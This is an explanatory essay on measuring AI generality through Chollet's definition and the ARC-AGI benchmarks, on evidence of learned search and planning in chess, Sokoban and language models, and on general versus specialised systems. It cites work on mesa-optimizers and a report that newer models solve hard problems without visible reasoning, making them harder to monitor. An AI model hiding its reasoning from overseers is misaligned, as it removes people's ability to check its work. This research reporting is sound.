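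Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also start from an average, a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. They add that two models with the same average can fail in different places, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty, and call a model more general if its successes are concentrated in one stretch of the scale instead of scattered along it. This rewards predictability, but it would also give a high score to a system that could do only the easiest tasks, so it has to be combined with a measure of how hard the tasks a model can do are.

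### Chollet's definition

In 2019, François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all, because anyone with enough data can produce a skilled system. AlphaZero's wins at chess show that it is skilled, but it played 44 million practice games first, so they aren't evidence that it learns quickly. A programmer can also make a program skilled by writing in the answers, which doesn't help it deal with anything new.

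Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, for tasks that a system learns to do to a chosen standard,

intelligence = average of [difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Priors are the relevant information the system had before training, and experience is the relevant information it took in during training. Difficulty is how much of the solution the practice cases leave undetermined. In the full formula, Chollet also weights each task by how much we value skill at it.

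Suppose two learners, Alice and Beth, reach the same standard at a task, so an ordinary exam would give them equal marks. Each began with 20% of the information in the solution. Alice practises on a few cases, takes in another 30%, and works out the remaining half herself, so she scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Beth practises on nearly every case, takes in 75%, and has only 5% left to work out, so she scores 0.05 ÷ (0.2 + 0.75), or about 0.05.

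Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for universal intelligence. He instead designed a test that holds them roughly constant, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. It relies only on priors that people share from early childhood, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience, and uses a new rule, which keeps the tasks difficult.

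### From grids to games

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and its correct output. In one task, every input has green lines on a black background, and the output is the same grid with the areas enclosed by green filled in yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then produce the exact output grid for a new input. Most people can do this in a minute or so without having seen that rule before.

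ARC-AGI-1 used fairly simple rules of this sort. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to combine. Several rules may interact, a shape may stand for an instruction, or the right rule may depend on context.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that players have to explore, infer the rules, recover from wrong guesses and carry what they learn from one level to the next. They also have to discover what counts as winning. Passive tests can't measure these abilities, which was Legg and Hutter's complaint about the C-test.

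The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player takes as well as whether they finish. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public to set the standard. It first compared AI systems with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this strict standard made luck a large part of the score, because a player can make a lucky first choice when a game hides information. ARC Prize now uses the median among people who completed the level as the baseline.

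| Version | What it tests | People | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding one rule from a few grids | Roughly 85% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combining rules and reading context | About 60% on average | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learning a game without instructions | Solved every game, though not every person did | 100%, or 81.2% with the standard software |

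The percentages for people measure different things. On ARC-AGI-2 the figure is the average participant's score, while on ARC-AGI-3 it means that every game had some people who could finish it.

### Scores and costs

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored over 75%, as The Decoder reports.

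AI systems took less time to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, but for $30 a task. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and models from two other companies above 93%.

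The contest winners caught up too, on much smaller budgets. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden tasks and that four teams passed 85%. Entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours, or about 12 minutes of one processor's time for each of the contest's 240 tasks. Separate copies of a language model wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples, and another step revised the candidate answers.

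When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model reached 1%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6 was listed at 99.95% on 2 September.

Part of this jump came from the software around the model, usually called a harness, which shows the model each frame of the game and passes back its moves. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and kept only the model's notes. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this had lowered GPT-5.6's score. OpenAI enabled one setting that kept the reasoning between moves and another that summarised the earlier part of a long game instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without each company's own settings makes the comparison fair.

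ARC Prize now publishes results for both. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and Faisal reports a higher standard score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The scores with OpenAI's features seem fairer to compare with people's, because people keep their train of thought between moves. But those scores measure a model together with its software, so the standard scores are better for comparing models.

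Running GPT-6 Astra on the full hidden set cost $26,098 for the 62.7% result and $18,817 for the 99.9% result. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. The energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Either human figure could be compared with the model's cost, and Yudkowsky faced a similar choice when he tried to divide optimization by resources.

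Chollet's formula counts only priors and experience, not money or computation. The number of actions in a game is a fair measure of experience in that game. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's features and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep the advantage of needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

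### Generality or a family of puzzles

Dhar and colleagues doubt that tests like ARC measure anything general. They compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their rankings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that users didn't always prefer the models with higher ARC scores. ARC scores also didn't reliably predict performance on practical tasks. The comparison with practical tasks is stronger evidence, because users may vote for an answer that is merely pleasant to read.

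Small specialised programs also do surprisingly well, even though they can't hold a conversation or write an email. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to a network that solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with about 7 million parameters, far fewer than any modern language model has. It solved only about 8% of ARC-AGI-2, but by late 2026 a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on that test.

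In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the examples. Built-in pattern-matchers guide the search, and the program uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. They also built a version that recovers equations from measurements in physics and biology, so the method has some breadth, but as with AlphaZero, people had to adapt it.

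In Chollet's terms, these designers supplied priors about grid puzzles, and leaderboard scores aren't adjusted for those priors, so the same score can mean different things. If a program was built for ARC, a good score shows that its designers understood the puzzles. A good score from a model that also translates, writes code and proves theorems is evidence of something broader, though other tests are needed to measure that breadth.

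ARC Prize describes its ARC-AGI series as a way to find the remaining gap between AI and people. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings. A system that fails at something most people find easy has a gap, and it may have others even after it closes that one. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require new ideas rather than known ones.

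### Practice before the test

Some also suspect that companies trained their models for ARC. The Decoder says that laboratories were tuning their systems to the benchmark's particular logic. ARC Prize answers that nobody can memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games that count toward the score, because it keeps them hidden.

This deals with memorised answers but not with practice on similar games. A company could generate thousands of such games and train a model on them, giving it a great deal of relevant experience before it meets the hidden ones. Chollet's formula would lower the model's score for that experience, but the benchmark counts only the actions taken in the hidden games, because outsiders can't see what went into training. When GPT-6 Astra needs half as many moves as a person, it has learned that game quickly given what it already knew, but the result can't show how much of that knowledge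 came from similar games.

Two facts suggest that tuning isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, while it was scoring under 8% on children's-style games. That score understated what the model could do, and two settings that involved no training roughly tripled it. The contest entry that Frieder describes scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games, and it recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in its own files as it played. However, it was trained on records of agents at work and designed specifically for the contest, so it is better evidence against memorisation than against practice.

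### Strange intelligence

All these measures compare AI systems with people. Morris and colleagues compare them with skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues with educated adults, and ARC Prize with members of the public. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that such comparisons encourage the mistaken view that AI advances along a single line from narrow intelligence, through human-level general intelligence, to superintelligence.

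They think human level is a poor reference point for generality. It shifts over time. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once machines mastered it. Human level is also arguably arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody proposes them as the standard. Humans also have limits of their own, such as being unable to sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

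Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is to placing systems on a line at all. Doing so requires dividing all possible goals and environments into types, giving each type a weight and combining the results. They argue that for any such formula, there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different answer. The ten-domain score supports their argument, since GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on how we combine the same ten numbers.

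A single scale works better for people than for machines because people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. A short IQ test can therefore predict a fair amount. Machines needn't follow this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and unfamiliar ones "strange intelligence". They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make.

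One silly mistake or one high test score therefore doesn't settle how general a system is. No one concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence, yet critics sometimes treat an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle as having no understanding at all. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that usually come with such a score in people.

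Even if one accepts all this, comparing systems with people can still be useful for some purposes. An employer who wants to know whether a system can take over a person's work has to compare it with people, even if that comparison is parochial. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a less human-centred definition, but adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that such definitions aren't right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for science. On that view, several measures can be useful at once, as long as nobody confuses them.

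Even without a single line, some comparisons aren't arbitrary. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Few real pairs are this simple. Deep Blue, for example, beats nearly everyone at chess. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. The choice of weights matters much more when both systems are broad. GPT-6.2 learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people but can't drive to the shops, and test scores can't determine how much weight each ability should get.

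## Whether trained neural networks contain world models and search

When GPT-6 Astra finishes an unfamiliar game in few moves, we can't tell from its score how it did so. It may have modelled the game and searched for a plan, as Beth does with her map. It may also have drawn on an enormous stock of habits, like Alice's memorised routes. Nobody wrote either method into the network. People choose its design and training data, and then gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Researchers have argued about which kind of algorithm to expect from this process, and since about 2024 they have had some success in finding out by looking inside networks.

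### Why training might produce search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the standard argument that neural networks can learn to search. They coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. The term refers to the model's internal algorithm, so a network that steers outcomes without such a search doesn't qualify.

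Part of their argument is about compression. Suppose training has to produce a network that can get through one long, complicated maze. The network could store every turn or contain a general method for solving mazes, which would take much less information. If training favours solutions with short descriptions, it may produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

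They also argue that varied tasks favour search. Training can put its effort into tuning habits, but it then has to divide that effort among all the situations the network will face. If it builds a search procedure instead, the network can apply the whole procedure to each situation. Hubinger and colleagues measure this effort in bits of optimization, as Yudkowsky does. Suppose training supplies P bits, there are N situations with nothing in common, and a search that contributes x bits costs f(x) bits to build. Each situation then gets

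(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 10 bits in each situation uses 200 of those bits. With 10 situations, habits alone give each one 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 bits, while building the search gives 800 ÷ 10 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, habits alone give 10 bits each and building the search gives 18. In this example, building the search gives more bits per situation once there are more than 20 situations.

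Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. A habit such as slowing down at junctions works in every town, so real habits cover more situations than the formula suggests.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth adds the argument from subproblems mentioned earlier, that one retargetable search takes less machinery than a separate method for each subproblem. A reader pointed out that the environment also creates some pressure towards general search, because agents often meet problems unlike any they have seen, and memorised answers aren't enough when failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that the essay should have included this.

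### What search costs a network

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov replied that the compression argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. A program's length does not indicate how long it takes to run. Bogosort, probably the shortest program for sorting a list, shuffles the list at random until it is in order. This takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for 10 items and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20.

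Human programmers like short programs because their own time is limited. Gradient descent is limited instead by the size of the network, which designers fix before training starts and which determines the amount of computation behind each output. Vendrov gives the example of a network that can perform at most 50 steps in a row, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to examine alternatives can't be used for better heuristics. The 50-step limit especially restricts search, because if each stage needs the results of the one before, the network soon runs out of steps, however much it can do in parallel.

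Vendrov also doubts that training favours short descriptions. He thinks gradient descent favours networks with small parameters, which isn't the same thing. If GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, had a short description, people should have been able to shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, he wrote in 2022, performance fell dramatically beyond a factor of about two. Another reader, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that redundancy can be spread over combinations of parameters, so a network can have plenty of it even if no single parameter can be removed. Bushnaq also had some unfinished mathematics suggesting that small parameters and short descriptions might go together. The compression argument seems weakest on this point, because nobody has established how strongly ordinary training favours short programs.

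Hubinger and colleagues had already expected that pressure to run quickly would discourage learned search, and that the ability to store intermediate results would encourage it. They also noted that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. Vendrov had made an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which offer few patterns for habits to exploit. After reading Wentworth's essay, he accepted that general methods for generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, but he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov calls a process search to the extent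 that it evaluates many candidates before choosing one, so he regards most human problem solving as "not very search-like". Wentworth also counts working on subproblems and constraints, which is most of what people do when they plan.

### A theorem about world models

Planning needs a world model as well as a search. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design or training.

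The theorem applies to policies that take a goal and the history so far as inputs. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules must never change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of the probability P of each next state, given the current state and the action.

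The proof shows how to extract this model by asking the agent to choose between goals. For example, the delivery robot's town might have a gate that opens only some of the time. An examiner who can't look inside the robot can find out how often by giving it goals. One such goal is to try the gate 100 times and either get through at most r times or get through more than r times. The robot's choice of action shows which alternative it is pursuing. When r is 0, a competent robot pursues "more than r", because it will almost certainly get through at least once. When r is 100, it pursues "at most r", which can't fail. If the examiner raises r one step at a time and the robot switches at 70, the gate must open about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every state and action, the examiner can reconstruct the rules of the whole environment.

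For a perfect agent, the error in each estimate shrinks roughly as 1/n. For an imperfect one, Richens and colleagues prove that it is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101. If it succeeds only 10% as often, the bound loosens to 0.2, but it tightens to 0.02 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore know its environment well if it keeps some chance of success at very long tasks. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can do nearly as well as the best possible agent without knowing much about them.

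Agents that consider only the next moment are exempt too. To reach a neighbouring state straight away, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's policy.

They tested the extraction method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem, but the recovered models still had a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

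The theorem doesn't show that a general agent searches. Suppose Alice has memorised a route for each of the 48,620 possible trips in her town. Anyone could draw a street map from her routes, so she has a world model in the theorem's sense, even though she never consults a map or compares two routes. Richens and colleagues likewise say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem does rule out an old hope in robotics, associated with Rodney Brooks, that an agent could become general without learning how its world works, because any set of habits large enough to be general must contain that knowledge in some form.

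### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is convenient for studying whether a network searches, because it is clear what looking ahead would involve. Vendrov was unsure whether AlphaZero's policy network searches, since it learns to imitate the results of a search and might have learned to search in the process.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network of this kind in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network came from Leela Chess Zero, a program with the same general design as AlphaZero. They removed the program's tree search and kept only the policy network, which rates the legal moves in a single pass through 15 layers. Without search, it was still rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

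The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a smaller, weaker version didn't, so simple habits were unlikely to be enough to solve them. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it chooses the knight's move.

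The researchers could test this because the network keeps separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. They ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They then copied the activations of a single square, at a single layer, from the altered run into the original one. Doing this in a middle layer to the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the average effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

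Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its values to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%, even though the network has about 1.5 million values of that type. They also trained a probe, a small program for reading a particular fact from the activations, which predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy. A similar probe on a network with random parameters reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself.

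This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but it concerns a single line of play in unusually difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested whether the network compares different lines, which is closer to what most people mean by search. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it were evaluating both. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but they were weak at that distance and depended heavily on the type of position.

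The network doesn't always play the right move after finding it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would output if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97% of cases the network's estimate of who was winning favoured the correct move.

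The problem arose in the last layers, which gave increasing weight to safe moves over aggressive ones, while the solutions to these puzzles usually involved giving up a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network played the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network evidently combines search with a bias toward safe moves, so finding a search algorithm inside it is not enough to predict what it will do.

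In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to play chess without a search program around it. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), it reached grandmaster strength by learning to approximate a strong engine that does search. Much of the searching therefore took place before the network played a game, and training stored the results in the network's parameters. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network may also look ahead internally, because it is similar to Leela's in design and strength. The experiment shows that a program can play very well without explicit search, but not whether the network searches internally.

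### Plans in a Sokoban network

Leela's network learned from a program that searched, so its look-ahead may come partly from that program. Networks that play Sokoban had no such program to learn from. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible to solve. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems that Bylander studied.

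Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such games in 2019. It learned by trial and error, without being given a world model or a search procedure. It outperformed agents such as MuZero, which have both, and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This behaviour resembled planning, but learned rules of thumb might also have produced it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, and their combined predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

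The network revised its paths as it computed. In one level, it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues could steer the network into carrying out different plans by altering its internal ones, so the plans were a cause of its behaviour. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time.

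Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent a direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time in the direction a push would move the box, so they contain part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps. This process, which programmers call backtracking, allows another route to form.

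To test this account, the researchers repeatedly erased the stored values in some channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still caused a drop of 41.3%. In another test, the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. The network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

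Extra computing time helps the network less than one might expect from a planner. Processing the starting position ten times before the first move raised its success rate by only 4.7%. The network had also learned to gain time by "pacing" around the level until its plan had settled, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues.

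These experiments are the clearest evidence that training alone can produce a planner. They also fit the conditions that both sides of the earlier argument named, because the network is recurrent, can store intermediate results, and faces a new layout in every level. But the network is still a narrow planner. It plans new paths when the targets move, much as the delivery robot accepts a new address. Nobody has shown that it could accept a different sort of objective, such as blocking a doorway with a box, and its path-building machinery seems to have only one purpose.

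### Language models, in their heads and on paper

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network. The model could plan within a single pass by working out something about later words, which nobody can read directly, or it could plan in text by writing out possible approaches and examining them.

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from a 2025 experiment on rhyme. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. Before the model began that line, features representing the word "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". It had apparently chosen the last word first and then written the line to lead up to it.

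According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a model is planning for a later word only if an internal feature represents that word and also influences the words the model writes before it. For example, a feature for "apple" might cause the model to write "an" instead of "a". Without that influence, the feature may just be information the model carries.

Much of the other evidence meets only the information requirement. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal states contain about its future output. In tasks that required looking further ahead, the states contained information about tokens beyond the next one. This is compatible with planning, but it could also occur simply because the model's current state and its later words depend on the same topic.

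*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for plans at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme had appeared. Most of the models had information there that could have served as a plan, but they didn't use it. They kept relying on the last word of the finished line as they wrote the next one. These models included every size of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters and every size of Llama 3 up to 70 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) associates hidden planning with larger models, but size can't be sufficient if a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't plan this way.

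Choosing a rhyme in advance also takes only modest planning. It is like the delivery robot choosing the bridge as a subgoal without doing the rest of its search. Researchers have described how a Sokoban-playing network plans, almost connection by connection, but they have no comparably complete description for language models.

In written reasoning, by contrast, any search is visible in the text. A model may try an approach, reach a contradiction, go back and try something else. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's revised plans with the self-corrections in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. Writing also loosens the limit Vendrov emphasised. If a network can take 50 steps in a row per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 50,000, because each pass can build on the tokens produced by earlier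 ones.

A model can therefore carry out a long search even if no single pass contains one. Each pass might only produce a sensible next line from learned patterns, while the accumulated text records what the model has tried. So an experiment that finds no search inside the network doesn't prove that the whole system can't search. And a page of careful reasoning doesn't show how the network produced each line.

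Models have quickly become able to do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

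That result doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. It may search internally, as the chess and Sokoban networks do to some extent, or it may recognise the type of problem and go almost directly to the answer. The 40 minutes a person takes don't settle the question, because a system that has learned a better method may need no search where a student needs a long one. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's internal values as it works and see which changes alter the answer, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

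## How general-purpose models compare with specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system built for one job to outperform a general-purpose model at that job, because it doesn't have to share its capacity among unrelated tasks. In late 2026, specialised systems were still far ahead at chess and at predicting how proteins fold. In several other fields, general-purpose models had caught up or moved ahead, sometimes within a few months.

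### Chess and Go

*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested language models against Dragon 1, a chess engine that can play at reduced strength. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached an estimated Elo rating of about 758, slightly better than an average player and far below a master. Stockfish has a rating above 3,600 on lists where engines play one another. The two scales don't match exactly, but the mismatch is too small to explain a gap of nearly 2,900 points. The strongest language models scored 90% or more against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, whereas a competent engine would almost never lose a game to such an opponent.

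The o3 model dates from early 2025. GPT-5.5-generation models were rated around 1,100, which is still the level of a casual player, and the GPT-6 models may well have improved on that.

General-purpose models struggle at board games partly because their world models are unreliable. The Spectator describes the illegal moves that ChatGPT made when people first tried it at chess in 2022. A model that moves a piece illegally has lost track of the position, and searching further ahead from the wrong position doesn't help. Go would probably be even harder to follow in text, since the board has 361 points and a single capture can remove a dozen stones.

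A transformer trained to imitate an engine plays at grandmaster strength, as the previous section explained, so the design of the network isn't the obstacle. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave a small general model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models. Both results suggest that language models are weak at chess mainly because they have had little of the right practice. AlphaZero, by comparison, practised on 44 million games. Companies have little reason to provide that practice when anyone can download Stockfish for free.

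### Translation and driving

Translation researchers compare systems every year in a contest called WMT. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) invited entries for any of 30 language pairs, and their report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, called for an end to easy test sets.

The contest also shows how hard it is to rank translations. The organisers first published a ranking based on automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this ranking may favour systems that re-rank, which means they write many translations of a sentence, estimate the quality of each with an automatic measure, and submit the one that scores highest. If the contest's measure has similar flaws, it will score these translations higher than a reader would. The organisers therefore treated the ranking by human judges as the official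 one.

By 2026 it was hard to say which entries in translation contests were specialists. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to turn large language models into efficient translators. In one track every entrant started from Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose Google model with 12 billion parameters, and had to make it smaller or faster while keeping its translations good. The specialist in this contest is a general model cut down to save memory and time, and its knowledge of languages comes from general training. These savings have a limit, as the paper's subtitle, "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression", indicates.

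The main translation contest has also moved towards what language models do well. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the texts would come with instructions on how to translate them. Someone might ask for a formal tone, or for product names to stay in English. A language model can process such a request like any other text, but an encoder-decoder trained only on pairs of sentences cannot take it. The new language pairs included English into Ladin and into Northern Sámi. Both languages have few speakers, so there is little text to train a separate system on.

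Waymo's self-driving cars combine the two approaches in a similar way. Waymo trains part of its software with Gemini and trains small, fast networks to imitate large ones, so the car gets some of a general model's knowledge without waiting for that model to run.

### Proteins

AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is the best example of the benefits of specialisation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold's designers built the network around such clues and trained it on shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

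In November 2026 OpenAI tested how far a general model could get without any of that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes one case, a small protein meant to attach to a receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support such a fit. This resembles Wentworth's picture of search, in which a planner settles the main constraint before working out the details.

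The table compares OpenAI's models with specialised ones. The figures come from 凤凰网, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) and Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a protein's shape from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |
| Design small proteins that bind to a target, tested in a laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
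| Design a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule sits in a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

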